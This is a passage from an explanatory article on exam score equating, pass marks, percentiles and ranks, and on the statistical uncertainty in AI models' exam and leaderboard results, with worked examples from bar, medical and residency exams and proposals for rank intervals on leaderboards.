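Here $\theta$ is the candidate's proficiency, $b$ is the question's difficulty, $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones, and $c$ is the chance of a lucky guess. Software estimates these values for the whole paper, then adjusts them until the anchors match their earlier results as closely as possible.

Boards can't equate essays like this, because there are few essay questions and candidates would remember them. Instead, according to The Bar Examiner (2017), the NCBE's magazine, each state usually rescales its candidates' essay marks to have the same average and spread as their MBE scores. If the MBE average is 142, the average essay becomes 142 whether the examiners gave it 50% or 70% of the points.

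### The pass mark is a separate decision

Equating ensures that a score of 135 means the same in every edition, but someone still has to decide whether 135 is enough to pass. The US Medical Licensing Examination sets the required level of proficiency before candidates sit the exam and keeps it the same across editions of different difficulty (USMLE, 2024). It can also change the level. *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025* (USMLE, 2025) reports that the programme raised the pass mark for its clinical knowledge exam from 214 to 218, so a score of 216 would no longer pass. Before making the change, the programme consulted outside panels of physicians and educators and reviewed surveys, performance trends and data on the precision of scores.

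Pass marks also differ by place. NCBE's *Guidance Brief on the Recommended NextGen UBE Passing Score Range* (2025) recommends a pass mark between 610 and 620 for the new bar exam, equivalent to 260–270 on the old one. More than 80 panellists helped identify the range by judging what a minimally qualified candidate should be able to do. However, each jurisdiction chooses its own mark, so the same score can pass in one state and fail in another.

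Grading on a curve, by contrast, fixes the share of candidates who succeed. The two US boards don't do this. NCBE (2026) reported that the average MBE score fell from 142.4 in July 2025 to 140.7 in July 2026, and because the scores are equated, a harder paper doesn't explain the drop. The Spanish residency exam, the MIR, works more like a curve, because candidates compete for a limited number of posts and choose them in order of rank.

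Exam boards sometimes change the scoring of one edition after the exam. In California, 63.6% of candidates passed the February 2025 bar exam, after widespread technical problems led to scoring adjustments. The Daily Journal (2026) reported a pass rate of 30.8% a year later. A model that narrowly passes under one year's scoring might fail under another's.

### Models on a scale built for people

Researchers can place a model on an exam's official scale if the exam board publishes the difficulty of its questions. *Class of LLMs* (Correia, de Castro and colleagues, 2026) did this for 22 models on Brazil's 2025 Enamed. It used Inep's difficulty values for the 90 questions that counted towards official scores. Those values come from a simpler statistical model with $a = 1$ and $c = 0$. One AI model failed to produce usable answers, and 16 of the other 21 reached the pass mark of 60 points.

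| Model | Correct answers (of 90) | Official scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89 | 137.2 | Pass |
| GPT-5 | 88 | 131.9 | Pass |
| Sabiá 4 | 84 | 110.3 | Pass |
| Qwen 3 14B | 73 | 86.5 | Pass |
| Qwen 3 4B | 53 | 62.6 | Pass |
| MMed-Llama-3-8B | 46 | 55.4 | Fail |

On this paper, a higher raw score always converts to a higher scaled score, so the conversion can't change the order of the models, but it does affect how large the gaps between them look. One extra correct answer adds about one scaled point near the pass mark but more than five between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which makes a one-question lead look substantial.

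Interpolating between the published scores puts the pass mark at 51 correct answers. The margin of error at that score is about nine questions in either direction, and eight of the 21 models scored within that margin of the pass mark. Correia and colleagues also graded the models as if they were a medical school's graduating class, and the class earned a 4 on the official scale of 1 to 5. It would have earned a 3 if Qwen 3 4B had answered three fewer questions correctly.

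Comparing scaled scores from different editions can mislead, because equating assumes that a question that is hard for one group of test-takers is also relatively hard for another. If this year's paper in the invented example was harder for people but not for models, a model with 142 correct answers on both papers would get 142 last year and the equivalent of 146 this year. It would seem to have improved because human candidates found this year's paper harder.

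The assumption holds only loosely for models. García-Hidalgo and colleagues compared the share of candidates who answered each question correctly with the share of 12 model configurations that did, for 828 questions from four Spanish health exams. The rank correlation was 0.40 (interval 0.34–0.45), ranging from 0.30 for medicine to 0.49 for psychology. All 12 configurations correctly answered 147 questions that fewer than half of the candidates got right.

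A low correlation was partly inevitable, because the many questions that all the configurations answered correctly can't be ranked by how hard models find them. The researchers therefore simulated models that found the same questions hard as people did but were uniformly better at answering them. Even with the models' scores near the maximum, the simulation predicted a correlation of 0.63 and only 51 questions that all the configurations would answer correctly. The results therefore don't fit the most obvious explanation, that models are simply very good candidates. The simulation doesn't rule out every account based on a single scale of difficulty, and the researchers lacked the individual candidates' answers needed for a formal test. *RIDE* (2025), a study of competition mathematics, similarly reports a correlation of −0.52 between human difficulty ratings and models' accuracy, where perfect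 agreement would be −1.

Whole papers may match better than single questions. In the Spanish data, the four exams have the same order of difficulty for people and models:

| Exam | Candidates' accuracy on questions they answered | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 67.7% | 95.9% |
| Pharmacy | 65.6% | 94.6% |
| Nursing | 61.7% | 92.9% |
| Psychology | 55.2% | 89.8% |

Four exams could fall in the same order of difficulty for people and models by chance about 4% of the time, and each exam has its own group of candidates. The gap between the easiest and hardest exam is about twice as large for people as for models, so adding the human difference to the models' scores would overcorrect them.

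Comparing model scores across two editions doesn't require anchor questions, because the same unchanged model can take both. The NCBE linked its old and new bar exams in a similar way, using people who took both.

### GPT-4 and the 90th percentile

A percentile is the share of a comparison group that scored lower. The percentile for a given score can change between editions, even when equating has made the scores comparable, because the group changes.

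When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated US bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test-takers. The model scored 298 out of 400, with 158 on the multiple-choice part and 140 on the written part. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of the percentile. The NCBE doesn't publish percentiles for the exam, and OpenAI's report cited no source for its figure. But the figure matched an Illinois chart for February 2019, which put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

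Most people who sit the exam in February are repeating it after failing. In 2026, repeat candidates made up about 71% of those who took the February MBE, according to NCBE (2026), and about 24% of those who took it in July. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez therefore compared several groups:

| Score | February candidates | July candidates | First-time candidates | Those who passed |
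|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 | 58th | 37th | 31st | 0 |
| 280 | 73rd | 48th | 41st | 15th |
| 290 | 85th | 59th | 53rd | 31st |
| 300 | 90th | 70th | 64th | 48th |
| 310 | 94th | 82nd | 74th | 62nd |
| 330 | 99th | 96th | 88th | 83rd |

GPT-4's exact score of 298 was at about the 68th percentile of July candidates, the 62nd of first-time candidates and the 45th of those who passed. (The abstract gives 48th for those who passed, which is the figure for a score of 300.)

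The February and July figures come from the same state's charts, so the drop of about 20 percentile points between them is well supported. The other two columns are rougher because Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, with an average of 287.6 for first-time candidates, and worked out its spread from New York's pass rate. For the column on those who passed, Martínez also assumed a pass mark of 270.

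VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that the researchers who ran the original test rejected Martínez's conclusion. In an early draft they wrote only that GPT-4's score approached the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent exam, which is true of the February chart. But "the top 10% of test takers" suggests test-takers in general, and far more people take the exam in July (44,472 took the MBE in July 2026, compared with 18,063 that February).

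Percentiles also magnify small score differences where many candidates have similar scores. When Martínez reran the multiple-choice part, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 70.9% with a bare prompt to 79.5% with a detailed one that included worked examples, enough to move it from the 70th to the 95th percentile of July candidates. On the US clinical knowledge exam, a score of 245 is at the 37th percentile and 250 is at the 50th, although USMLE puts the standard error of a single score at about five points.

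GPT-4's essay mark is less certain than its multiple-choice score. The graders were lawyers but did not report any training as bar examiners, and they compared its essays with good answers published by Maryland instead of a formal marking guide. But the claim that GPT-4 passed is much safer than the claim about its percentile. With 158 on the multiple-choice part, it needed only 112 on the essays to reach 270, the most common pass mark. By Martínez's estimates, about 4% of first-time candidates score below 112 on the essays.

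### The same score on two Spanish rank curves

Ranks, like percentiles, depend on the other candidates. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues estimated where their four models would have placed among the MIR candidates. The health ministry no longer publishes a full list of results, so they built a curve for each year from the scores and ranks that the trade press reports for each specialty. The ranges in brackets come from the 95% interval of the model's net score.

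| Model | 2023 net score | Estimated 2023 rank | 2024 net score | Estimated 2024 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 142.7 | 1,628 (561–3,687) | 130.7 | 626 (233–2,025) |
| Qwen3-14B | 137.3 | 2,284 (643–4,189) | 129.3 | 719 (233–2,398) |
| MedGemma-27B | 130.7 | 3,029 (1,198–5,226) | 120.0 | 1,387 (250–3,883) |
| Qwen3-8B | 105.3 | 6,212 (4,058–7,962) | 94.7 | 4,843 (2,201–7,219) |

All four models got lower scores but better ranks in 2024 than in 2023. A net score of 130.7 gave MedGemma a rank of 3,029 in 2023 and Gemma a rank of 626 in 2024. *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance*, another study of the exam, reports that 13,711 people sat the 2024 edition. In a field of that size, a rank of 626 is in the top 5% and a rank of 3,029 is in the top 23%.

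The 2024 paper may have been harder. It seemed slightly harder for models in the study by Luengo Vera and colleagues, who call it the 2025 edition. If human candidates also found it harder, the same score should give a better rank.

How the researchers built the curves may also explain part of the difference. The 2023 curve has 88 points, including the last person admitted to each specialty, while the 2024 curve has 45 and uses only specialty averages. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues warn that the 2024 ranks are "optimistic" for this reason. Ranks also depend partly on candidates' academic records, so the estimates assume a typical record for each model. The order of the four models is the same in both years, but the change in their ranks is not evidence of progress.

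### When "passed the exam" is a safe claim

A single pass is good evidence of future passes only if the score is well above the pass mark. Suppose a model scores about 70% on a 200-question paper, the pass mark stays at the same percentage, and differences between editions add variation with a standard deviation of three points. If the model scored three points above the pass mark, it has about a 68% chance of passing the next edition. The chance rises to about 95% with a margin of ten points and 99% with 15. An equated pass mark changes with how difficult the edition is for people, so a narrow margin is less secure if the difficulty for models doesn't change in the same way.

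The pass mark on the Brazilian bar exam is 40 out of 80. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed all ten editions tested by at least 23 questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo passed nine, four of them by three questions or fewer. GPT-4's passing score on the 2021 Japanese radiology exam would have been a failing score in 2020 or 2022.

Many current models score so far above the pass mark that the edition hardly affects whether they pass. Eleven of the 21 models that Correia and colleagues scored on the Enamed passed by at least 11 questions. But their scores range from 62 to 89 out of 90, so knowing that a model passed gives almost no help in choosing among them.

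## What leaderboards would show with several editions and intervals

When most models pass an exam, a reader who has to pick one needs to know how certain each model's rank is. A leaderboard can show this by giving each model a rank interval instead of a single rank. The interval is the range of ranks the model could hold given the uncertainty in the scores.

### From gaps to positions

In this invented example, models A, B, C and D take the same three editions, which have 600 questions in total. A answers 528 correctly, B 522, C 516 and D 474. The first step is to compare each pair of models question by question and calculate an interval for the gap between their scores.

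| Pair | Gap in points | Discordant questions won by each | 95% interval for the gap | McNemar $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.0 | 16–10 | −0.7 to 2.7 | 0.33 |
| B and C | 1.0 | 17–11 | −0.7 to 2.7 | 0.34 |
| A and C | 2.0 | 21–9 | 0.2 to 3.8 | 0.043 |
| C and D | 7.0 | 68–26 | 3.9 to 10.1 | below 0.001 |
| B and D | 8.0 | 70–22 | 4.9 to 11.1 | below 0.001 |
| A and D | 9.0 | 72–18 | 6.0 to 12.0 | below 0.001 |

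Tested one at a time, four of the six gaps are significant, including A's lead over C. But running six tests makes at least one false positive more likely. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Uncorrected tests found at least one "significant" difference in 19% of the simulations, rather than 5%.

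The next step is therefore to correct for the number of comparisons. Holm's method does this for one model at a time. It orders A's three $p$-values from smallest to largest. The smallest has to be at most 0.05/3, or about 0.017, the next at most 0.05/2, or 0.025, and the last at most 0.05, and the procedure stops at the first failure. A's lead over D passes, but its lead over C fails because its $p$-value of 0.043 is more than 0.025.

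What remains is counting. Call one model "certainly" above another if the gap between them survives the correction. With $M$ models in the table,

$$\text{best position} = 1 + (\text{models certainly above}), \qquad \text{worst position} = M - (\text{models certainly below})$$

No model is certainly above A, B or C, and only D is certainly below them, so all three get the interval 1–3. D has three models certainly above it, so it gets position 4. An ordinary table would rank the four 1, 2, 3 and 4. Without the correction, A would have got 1–2 and C 2–3, based on a result that chance could easily have produced.

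The 95% guarantee holds for each model separately. A claim that every interval in the table is right at once needs a stricter correction.

### Three methods from 2026

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, built such intervals for 15 models on MMLU, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. (They correct the tests for "better" and "worse" separately, which would give the same intervals in the example above.) Their main finding is that the intervals depend on what counts as one piece of evidence. When they counted each of a model's 570,000 answers separately, nearly every model had its own clear position. When they averaged the answers within each subject and counted the 57 averages instead, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth.

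Both analyses gave the same average scores but supported different claims. We count answers to draw conclusions about those particular questions and prompts, and subjects to estimate performance on new subjects. For a recurring exam, the unit that corresponds to the subject is the edition.

They also describe an indifference margin, a gap too small to matter in practice. With a margin of two points, a model counts as better only if the data show that it leads by more than two points. This keeps a trivial difference on a very large test from counting as a clear win.

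*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), by the same two statisticians, extends this work to predict a model's position on a task it hasn't taken yet. Applied to exams, the method would compute a model's rank interval on each past edition, sort the lower ends and the upper ends of those intervals, and cut off a few extreme values on each side. The remaining range should contain the model's true position on the next edition, provided that edition comes from the same distribution as the old ones.

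The method needs many editions to give a strong guarantee. With $N$ editions, the cut-off step has an error rate of at least $2/(N+1)$, which is 18% for ten editions. Adding the 5% error rate of the individual intervals leaves a guarantee of about 77%, and at that setting the method cuts off nothing. A 90% guarantee, with a 5% error rate for each step, requires 39 editions, or 13 years of Brazilian bar exams. For their own MMLU results, Neuhof and Benjamini chose narrower ranges and accepted a guarantee of only 45%.

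A wide range can also have either of two causes. On TabArena, which compares 44 prediction methods on 51 datasets, two methods had identical overall ranges. One method's position changed a lot between datasets, and was precise on some and imprecise on others. The other method's position was imprecise on most datasets. More questions per dataset would help with the second method but wouldn't make the first one's position steadier. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the leaderboard also publishes results for each edition.

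Ordinary rank intervals assume that the number of questions is fixed in advance and that the results are checked once. But people check leaderboards while scores are still coming in, and may stop a test when the order seems clear. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked the intervals 200 times during a 2,000-question test. Ordinary rank intervals made at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the significance test. Their own method did so in 1.6%.

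The method works like a series of bets. For each pair of models, A and B, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on every question that A will outscore B. If A isn't better than B, the bets are at best fair, so the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most one in 20. The evidence therefore stays valid however often anyone checks it. The method lists the possible orderings of the models, discards an ordering when the bets against it average 20 units, and reports only what all the remaining orderings have in common.

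Stopping an evaluation early can save a lot of computing. Khosravi and Huo replayed the MMLU results of 395 older models and could determine which models belonged in the top three with 6.2% of the full evaluation. Close competitors took much longer to separate. Among the 20 best models, the method had confirmed only half of the true pairwise differences halfway through the evaluation.

An exam leaderboard that adds a new edition every year also involves repeated looks at the data, but it doesn't quite meet the method's conditions. The method requires a fixed set of models and questions that either arrive in random order or are drawn independently from one population. On such a leaderboard, new models keep appearing, and each edition's questions arrive together.

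### The mixed-effects model

With many models and several editions, one statistical model can replace dozens of separate comparisons. Mandujano Reyes writes the score of model $m$ on question $i$ in group $e$ as

$$s_{i,e,m} = \mu + \alpha_m + u_e + \delta_{i,e} + \epsilon_{i,e,m}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $\alpha_m$ is the effect of model $m$, estimated separately for each model. The term $\delta_{i,e}$ is the difficulty of a question for all models, $u_e$ is the difficulty shared by the questions in its group, and $\epsilon_{i,e,m}$ is everything else. Statisticians call $\alpha_m$ a fixed effect. They call $u_e$ and $\delta_{i,e}$ random effects because the analysis treats the groups and questions as a sample from a larger population and estimates only how much their difficulty varies. A mixed-effects model has both kinds of effect.

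Mandujano Reyes tested it on six small open models that had answered the same 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. Their scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Of the 15 gaps between pairs of models, five were significant before correction for multiple comparisons and three after. With a random effect for subject alone, the gaps had a standard error of 1.57 points. Adding an effect for each question reduced it to 1.30, almost the same as in a paired comparison. With both effects included, one of the three gaps narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.0034$ against a limit of 0.0033), so two sound methods can disagree about a borderline case.

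For a recurring exam, the group is the edition. Adding edition as a random effect widens the interval around a single score, because the analysis then allows for the next edition being harder or easier. It also helps when some models have missed an edition, since a model that took only the hard editions no longer looks weak for that reason. If every model took every edition, though, the edition term hardly affects the gaps between their scores.

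The gaps need one more term, for the model-by-edition interaction. If this interaction has a standard deviation of $\sigma_c$, and two models disagree on a share $d$ of the questions, then over $k$ editions of $n$ questions the standard error of a small gap is about

$$SE_{\text{gap}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_c^2}{k} + \frac{d}{kn}}$$

With $\sigma_c$ = 2 points and $d$ = 10%, the standard error is 3.0 points for a single paper of 1,000 questions and 1.6 points for five papers of 200 questions. Without the interaction term, it would be calculated as 1.0 in both cases, which would hide the advantage of using several editions.

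Two or three editions are too few to estimate that interaction. In one simulation, Mandujano Reyes found that the software could estimate both random effects as zero when the grouping was weak, which makes the results look more precise than they are. When every model has taken every edition, it is simpler to calculate the gap on each edition and treat those gaps as the data.

### Combining the editions

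Leaderboards usually combine results into one overall score, and the method they use can decide which model ranks first. *MathArena* (2025), a leaderboard for mathematics competitions, provides an example. It tested each model four times on every question. Two OpenAI models led on the four competitions with numerical answers, which had 143 questions in total. The models are now outdated, and the competitions were not editions of one exam, but the same arithmetic applies to exam editions.

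| Competition | Questions | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 | 89.2% | 91.7% |
| HMMT | 30 | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| BRUMO | 30 | 95.8% | 86.7% |
| SMT | 53 | 87.7% | 88.7% |
| **Pooled questions** | 143 | 501 of 572 answers | 501 of 572 answers |
| **Mean of the four scores** | | 87.6% | 87.4% |
| **Mean rank among 15 models** | | 2.0 | 1.75 |

The models o3 and o4-mini tie if we pool the questions from the four competitions. Of the two, o3 has the higher mean score, which *MathArena* published, but o4-mini has the better mean rank because it beat o3 on three of the four competitions. The pooled totals and mean ranks are new calculations from the published percentages.

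Pooling the questions from all editions gives longer editions more weight. This is sensible if the questions are the main source of uncertainty, but one long edition can dominate the result. Averaging the edition scores gives every edition the same weight. This suits an exam whose editions are all the same length, although both methods then give the same score.

Mean rank ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so a one-question win counts as much as a 20-question win. It also depends on which other models are in the table, but one very low score affects it less than it affects the mean score. On the Brazilian bar exam, Llama 3.1 405B got four more questions right than Sabiá 3 over ten editions. If we rank eight of the models on each edition, Sabiá 3 has the better average position, 4.6 against 5.1, because its suspiciously low score on the 32nd edition can lower its rank there by only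 a few places.

These three methods work only if the models took the same exam papers. Otherwise researchers can use network meta-analysis, which compares two models through a third that both were tested against. If one study finds that A beats B by three points and another finds that B beats C by two, the estimate for A over C is five points. The uncertainties also combine, so two margins of ±3 points give an indirect margin of ±4.2. The method assumes that B's lead over C would have been the same on the papers that A and B took, which is doubtful if the studies used different exams, languages and prompts.

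### What 120 pooled evaluations can establish

*Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* (Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) applied these methods to 120 evaluations from 41 studies, covering 16 models and ten exam systems in nine languages. All the models are old now, but the study is a good test of what such pooling can do.

A leaderboard with several editions and intervals would clearly separate model generations. GPT-3.5 scored 22.6 points lower than GPT-4 (interval 20.4 to 24.8). Dozens of evaluations on different exams support that gap, and no plausible difference between editions would close it.

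Kasagga and colleagues estimated the top models' leads over GPT-4 with both a network meta-analysis and a meta-regression, which predicts each study's result from its characteristics.

| Model | Lead over GPT-4, network meta-analysis | Lead over GPT-4, meta-regression |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 12.8 (5.1 to 20.6) | 12.1 (4.5 to 19.8) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.7 (1.9 to 19.4) | 12.7 (5.2 to 20.3) |
| GPT-4o | 6.7 (3.6 to 9.8) | 9.1 (5.5 to 12.8) |

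The top two models swap places between the columns, and their intervals overlap almost completely. Each model has only two evaluations. Only one of the 41 studies tested both, on 323 questions from the US licensing exam. A paired comparison within that study would be more informative about the two models than the whole network.

The studies also differ for reasons that nobody has identified. A statistic called $I^2$ gives the share of the variation between results that exceeds what sampling error would produce. It was 98.6% for all the results together and still 87.7% after adjusting for the type of model and the exam system, even though these two factors explained 89% of the real differences between studies. This is possible because the real differences had about 72 times the variance of the sampling error at first, and still had about seven times as much after the adjustment.

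The regression had no term for the edition, so edition effects are in that remainder, mixed with differences in prompts, model versions and question selection. Kasagga and colleagues reported scores that differed from those on the US exam by seven to eight points, lower on Chinese exams and higher on German ones, but a difference between exams is weak evidence of how much two papers of the same exam differ.

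The paper's robustness check doesn't show whether the ranking is stable either. The overall average stayed between 73.7% and 74.2% when any one study was removed, but that average covers all 16 models and could stay the same while the leaders changed places. Some background details are also unreliable, since the paper wrongly describes DeepSeek-R1 as a refinement of GPT-4.

### What leaderboards publish now

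Current leaderboards mostly test models on professional tasks rather than licensing exams, but they have the same problem of close scores on a limited set of questions.

Vals AI, a company that tests models on work in finance, coding, law and tax, publishes a combined score called the *Vals Index* (2026). On 25 November, the index listed 43 models. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 70.06%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 69.45% and Gemini 4 Neon with 69.23%. The ranking table shows scores to two decimals, without intervals. A chart on the same page has error bars of one standard error in each direction, which would cover the true value only about 68% of the time.

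Error bars also cover different things on different tests. Vals AI says its standard error reflects differences between questions for tests it runs once, but only differences between runs for tests it runs several times, like the intervals in the Brazilian medical study. For one repeated test, an archived benchmark on the AIME mathematics competition, Vals AI pooled the 2024 and 2025 editions and ran each eight times to reduce variance. With just 60 questions, a model scoring 85% has a margin of about ±9 points from a single run, and most of that could remain after eight runs.

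A new version of the index can also change the order of the models. On 6 October, according to Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, Gemini 4 Argon led Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 68.90% to 67.04%. By 25 November, Sonnet led by 69.45% to 67.37%. Vals AI had released a new version of the index between those dates, which probably explains the change. The October page also reported a tie for first place on one test, where Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both had perfect scores.

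Mercor, a company that builds tests of professional work, prints a margin next to each score on its four APEX tests. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Opus 5.5 led the accounting test with 61.8% ± 4.0, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 61.0% ± 3.7, so readers can see that the order is uncertain. On another test, two models were listed one above the other although both scored 73.8%. A rank interval would treat them alike. It would also use the gap between the models, which separate margins can't provide.

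*Intelligence Benchmarking*, by the research firm Artificial Analysis, lists nine tests in version 5.0 of the firm's index, with one, three or five runs each. The smallest, a set of physics problems, has 40 questions and five runs, and makes up 10% of the index. For a model that gets half of 40 questions right, the margin of error from one run is about ±15 percentage points, and five runs remove only part of it.

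Some leaderboards already publish rank intervals. *SWE-Duel* (2026), a tournament for coding agents, gives its top four entrants the intervals 1–5, 1–6, 1–7 and 1–7, and reports that it can't distinguish between any two entrants with adjacent ranks. Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, publishes a "rank spread" for each model. When Neuhof and Benjamini recalculated the spreads for 45 models with a correction for multiple comparisons, about half stayed the same and the others became wider.

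*MathArena* is the closest thing to an example for exam leaderboards to follow. From the start it kept the results of each competition separate, calculated rank intervals from paired tests, based the scores' margins of error on the number of questions and marked every model released after the competition. It has since moved from competitions to research mathematics. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), the main test now gets a new edition almost every month, made from recent papers, and each edition leaves the active ranking after three months. The paper reports that models nearly always do about equally well on editions from before and after the models' release, which could be checked only because the editions had been kept separate.

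### A minimum table for exam leaderboards

A useful table would list the editions and their dates, the number of questions, and the number of runs. For each model, it would give the score with its interval, the paired gap to the leader, the rank interval, and separate results for editions from before and after the model's training cutoff.

The number of editions matters as much as the layout. *MGSM-Pro* (2026), a multilingual mathematics test, compared models on several reworked versions of the same questions. Rankings from one version were unstable, and four of the top ten models still changed places when the number of versions rose from three to five. Going from five to ten made little difference. The intervals were about twice as wide with three versions as with five, as a standard calculation predicts: the 95% margin for an average is about 2.5 standard deviations with three values, 1.2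 with five and 0.7 with ten. New editions differ more than reworked questions do, so five is better seen as a minimum.

The top of the Brazilian bar exam table would look like this. The results come from one run on 800 questions across ten editions, from the 32nd (June 2021) to the 41st (July 2024).

| Model | Score (95% interval) | Points behind the leader (95% interval) | Rank interval | First nine editions | Newest edition |
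|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.5% (81.5–87.5) | – | 1–2 | 84.4% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o | 83.0% (80.5–85.5) | 1.5 (−1.8 to 4.8) | 1–2 | 82.6% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.4% (72.7–80.0) | 8.1 (5.3 to 10.9) | 3–7 | 76.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74.1% (69.2–79.0) | 10.4 (7.1 to 13.6) | 3–7 | 73.3% | 81.3% |
| Sabiá 3 | 73.6% (65.8–81.4) | 10.9 (4.5 to 17.3) | 2–7 | 73.1% | 78.8% |

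These are new calculations that treat the edition as the unit, so they include the variation between exam papers. The rank intervals use Holm's correction and count positions among eight of the 14 models: these five, Amazônia AI, Grok 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Including all 14 would probably make the lower intervals longer. Splitting the editions at the training cutoff would require a date for each version of each model, so the last two columns instead set apart the newest edition, which is the least likely to have been in the training data.

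Claude and GPT-4o share the top two positions, and the data can't separate the models below them. A single edition would have supported much less. GPT-4o came first on the 41st edition, but its rank interval from that edition alone would have been at least as wide as 1–5, because its leads over the next four models were too small to remain significant after the correction.

Sabiá 3 is the only one of the lower three models that could still be second, because its very low score on the 32nd edition makes its results so variable that the gap to GPT-4o is no longer certain. If we replace that score with the 57 that its other results suggest, its average rises but its rank interval changes from 2–7 to 3–7. The low score, probably caused by a testing fault, therefore lowered the model's average but improved its best possible rank. Individual results still need to be checked when a leaderboard reports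 rank intervals.

### Costs and objections

More editions take more money and work. Exam boards have already written the questions, so the extra work is collecting the papers, checking the answer keys and running the models. Running a model once on each of five papers takes no more answers than running it five times on one paper. Leaderboards that have to produce their own questions need more money and work. Dekoninck and colleagues put one edition at about $100 for AI use plus a day of human review, and they skipped the July 2026 edition for lack of funding.

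Old exam papers can also leak into training data. Dekoninck and colleagues deal with this by retiring old editions, but that would leave an annual exam with at most one or two usable papers at any time. Separate columns for old and new editions suit such an exam better. They keep the precision that older papers add and let readers see whether a model does suspiciously well on them.

A shared position is useful even to readers who want a winner, though it may look like a refusal to answer. A hospital that can use only one system for a given job learns from "three models share positions 1–3" that it can choose among those three on other grounds, such as price. On the *Vals Index*, for example, the first three models are within a point of one another, but Claude Fable 5.2 costs $17.94 per test and Gemini 4 Neon $7.40. Someone who considers a gap of two points unimportant has a good reason to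 take the cheaper one. A leaderboard can still print the highest score first, as long as it marks the position as shared.

The most serious worry is that wide intervals could hide real progress. Overlapping rank intervals don't mean that two models are equally good, but a careless reader may treat "not shown to be better" as "no better". The correction for multiple comparisons makes this worse as a table grows. With two models, a lead of six questions can be significant. In a table of 43, each model is compared with 42 others, and its first significant win requires a lead of at least 11 questions, even though the models' answers haven't changed.

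Part of the solution is to choose the important comparisons in advance. A developer who wants to know whether a new model beats its predecessor needs one paired test, not 42, and can publish the gap with its interval next to the general ranking. Readers can see from an interval of −0.5 to 4.5 points that a useful improvement is quite possible and a large decline is unlikely.

Large improvements remain visible. The best score on *MathArena*'s current tests rose from just under 20% for GPT-5 to 80.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol in about a year, a change far bigger than any margin discussed here.
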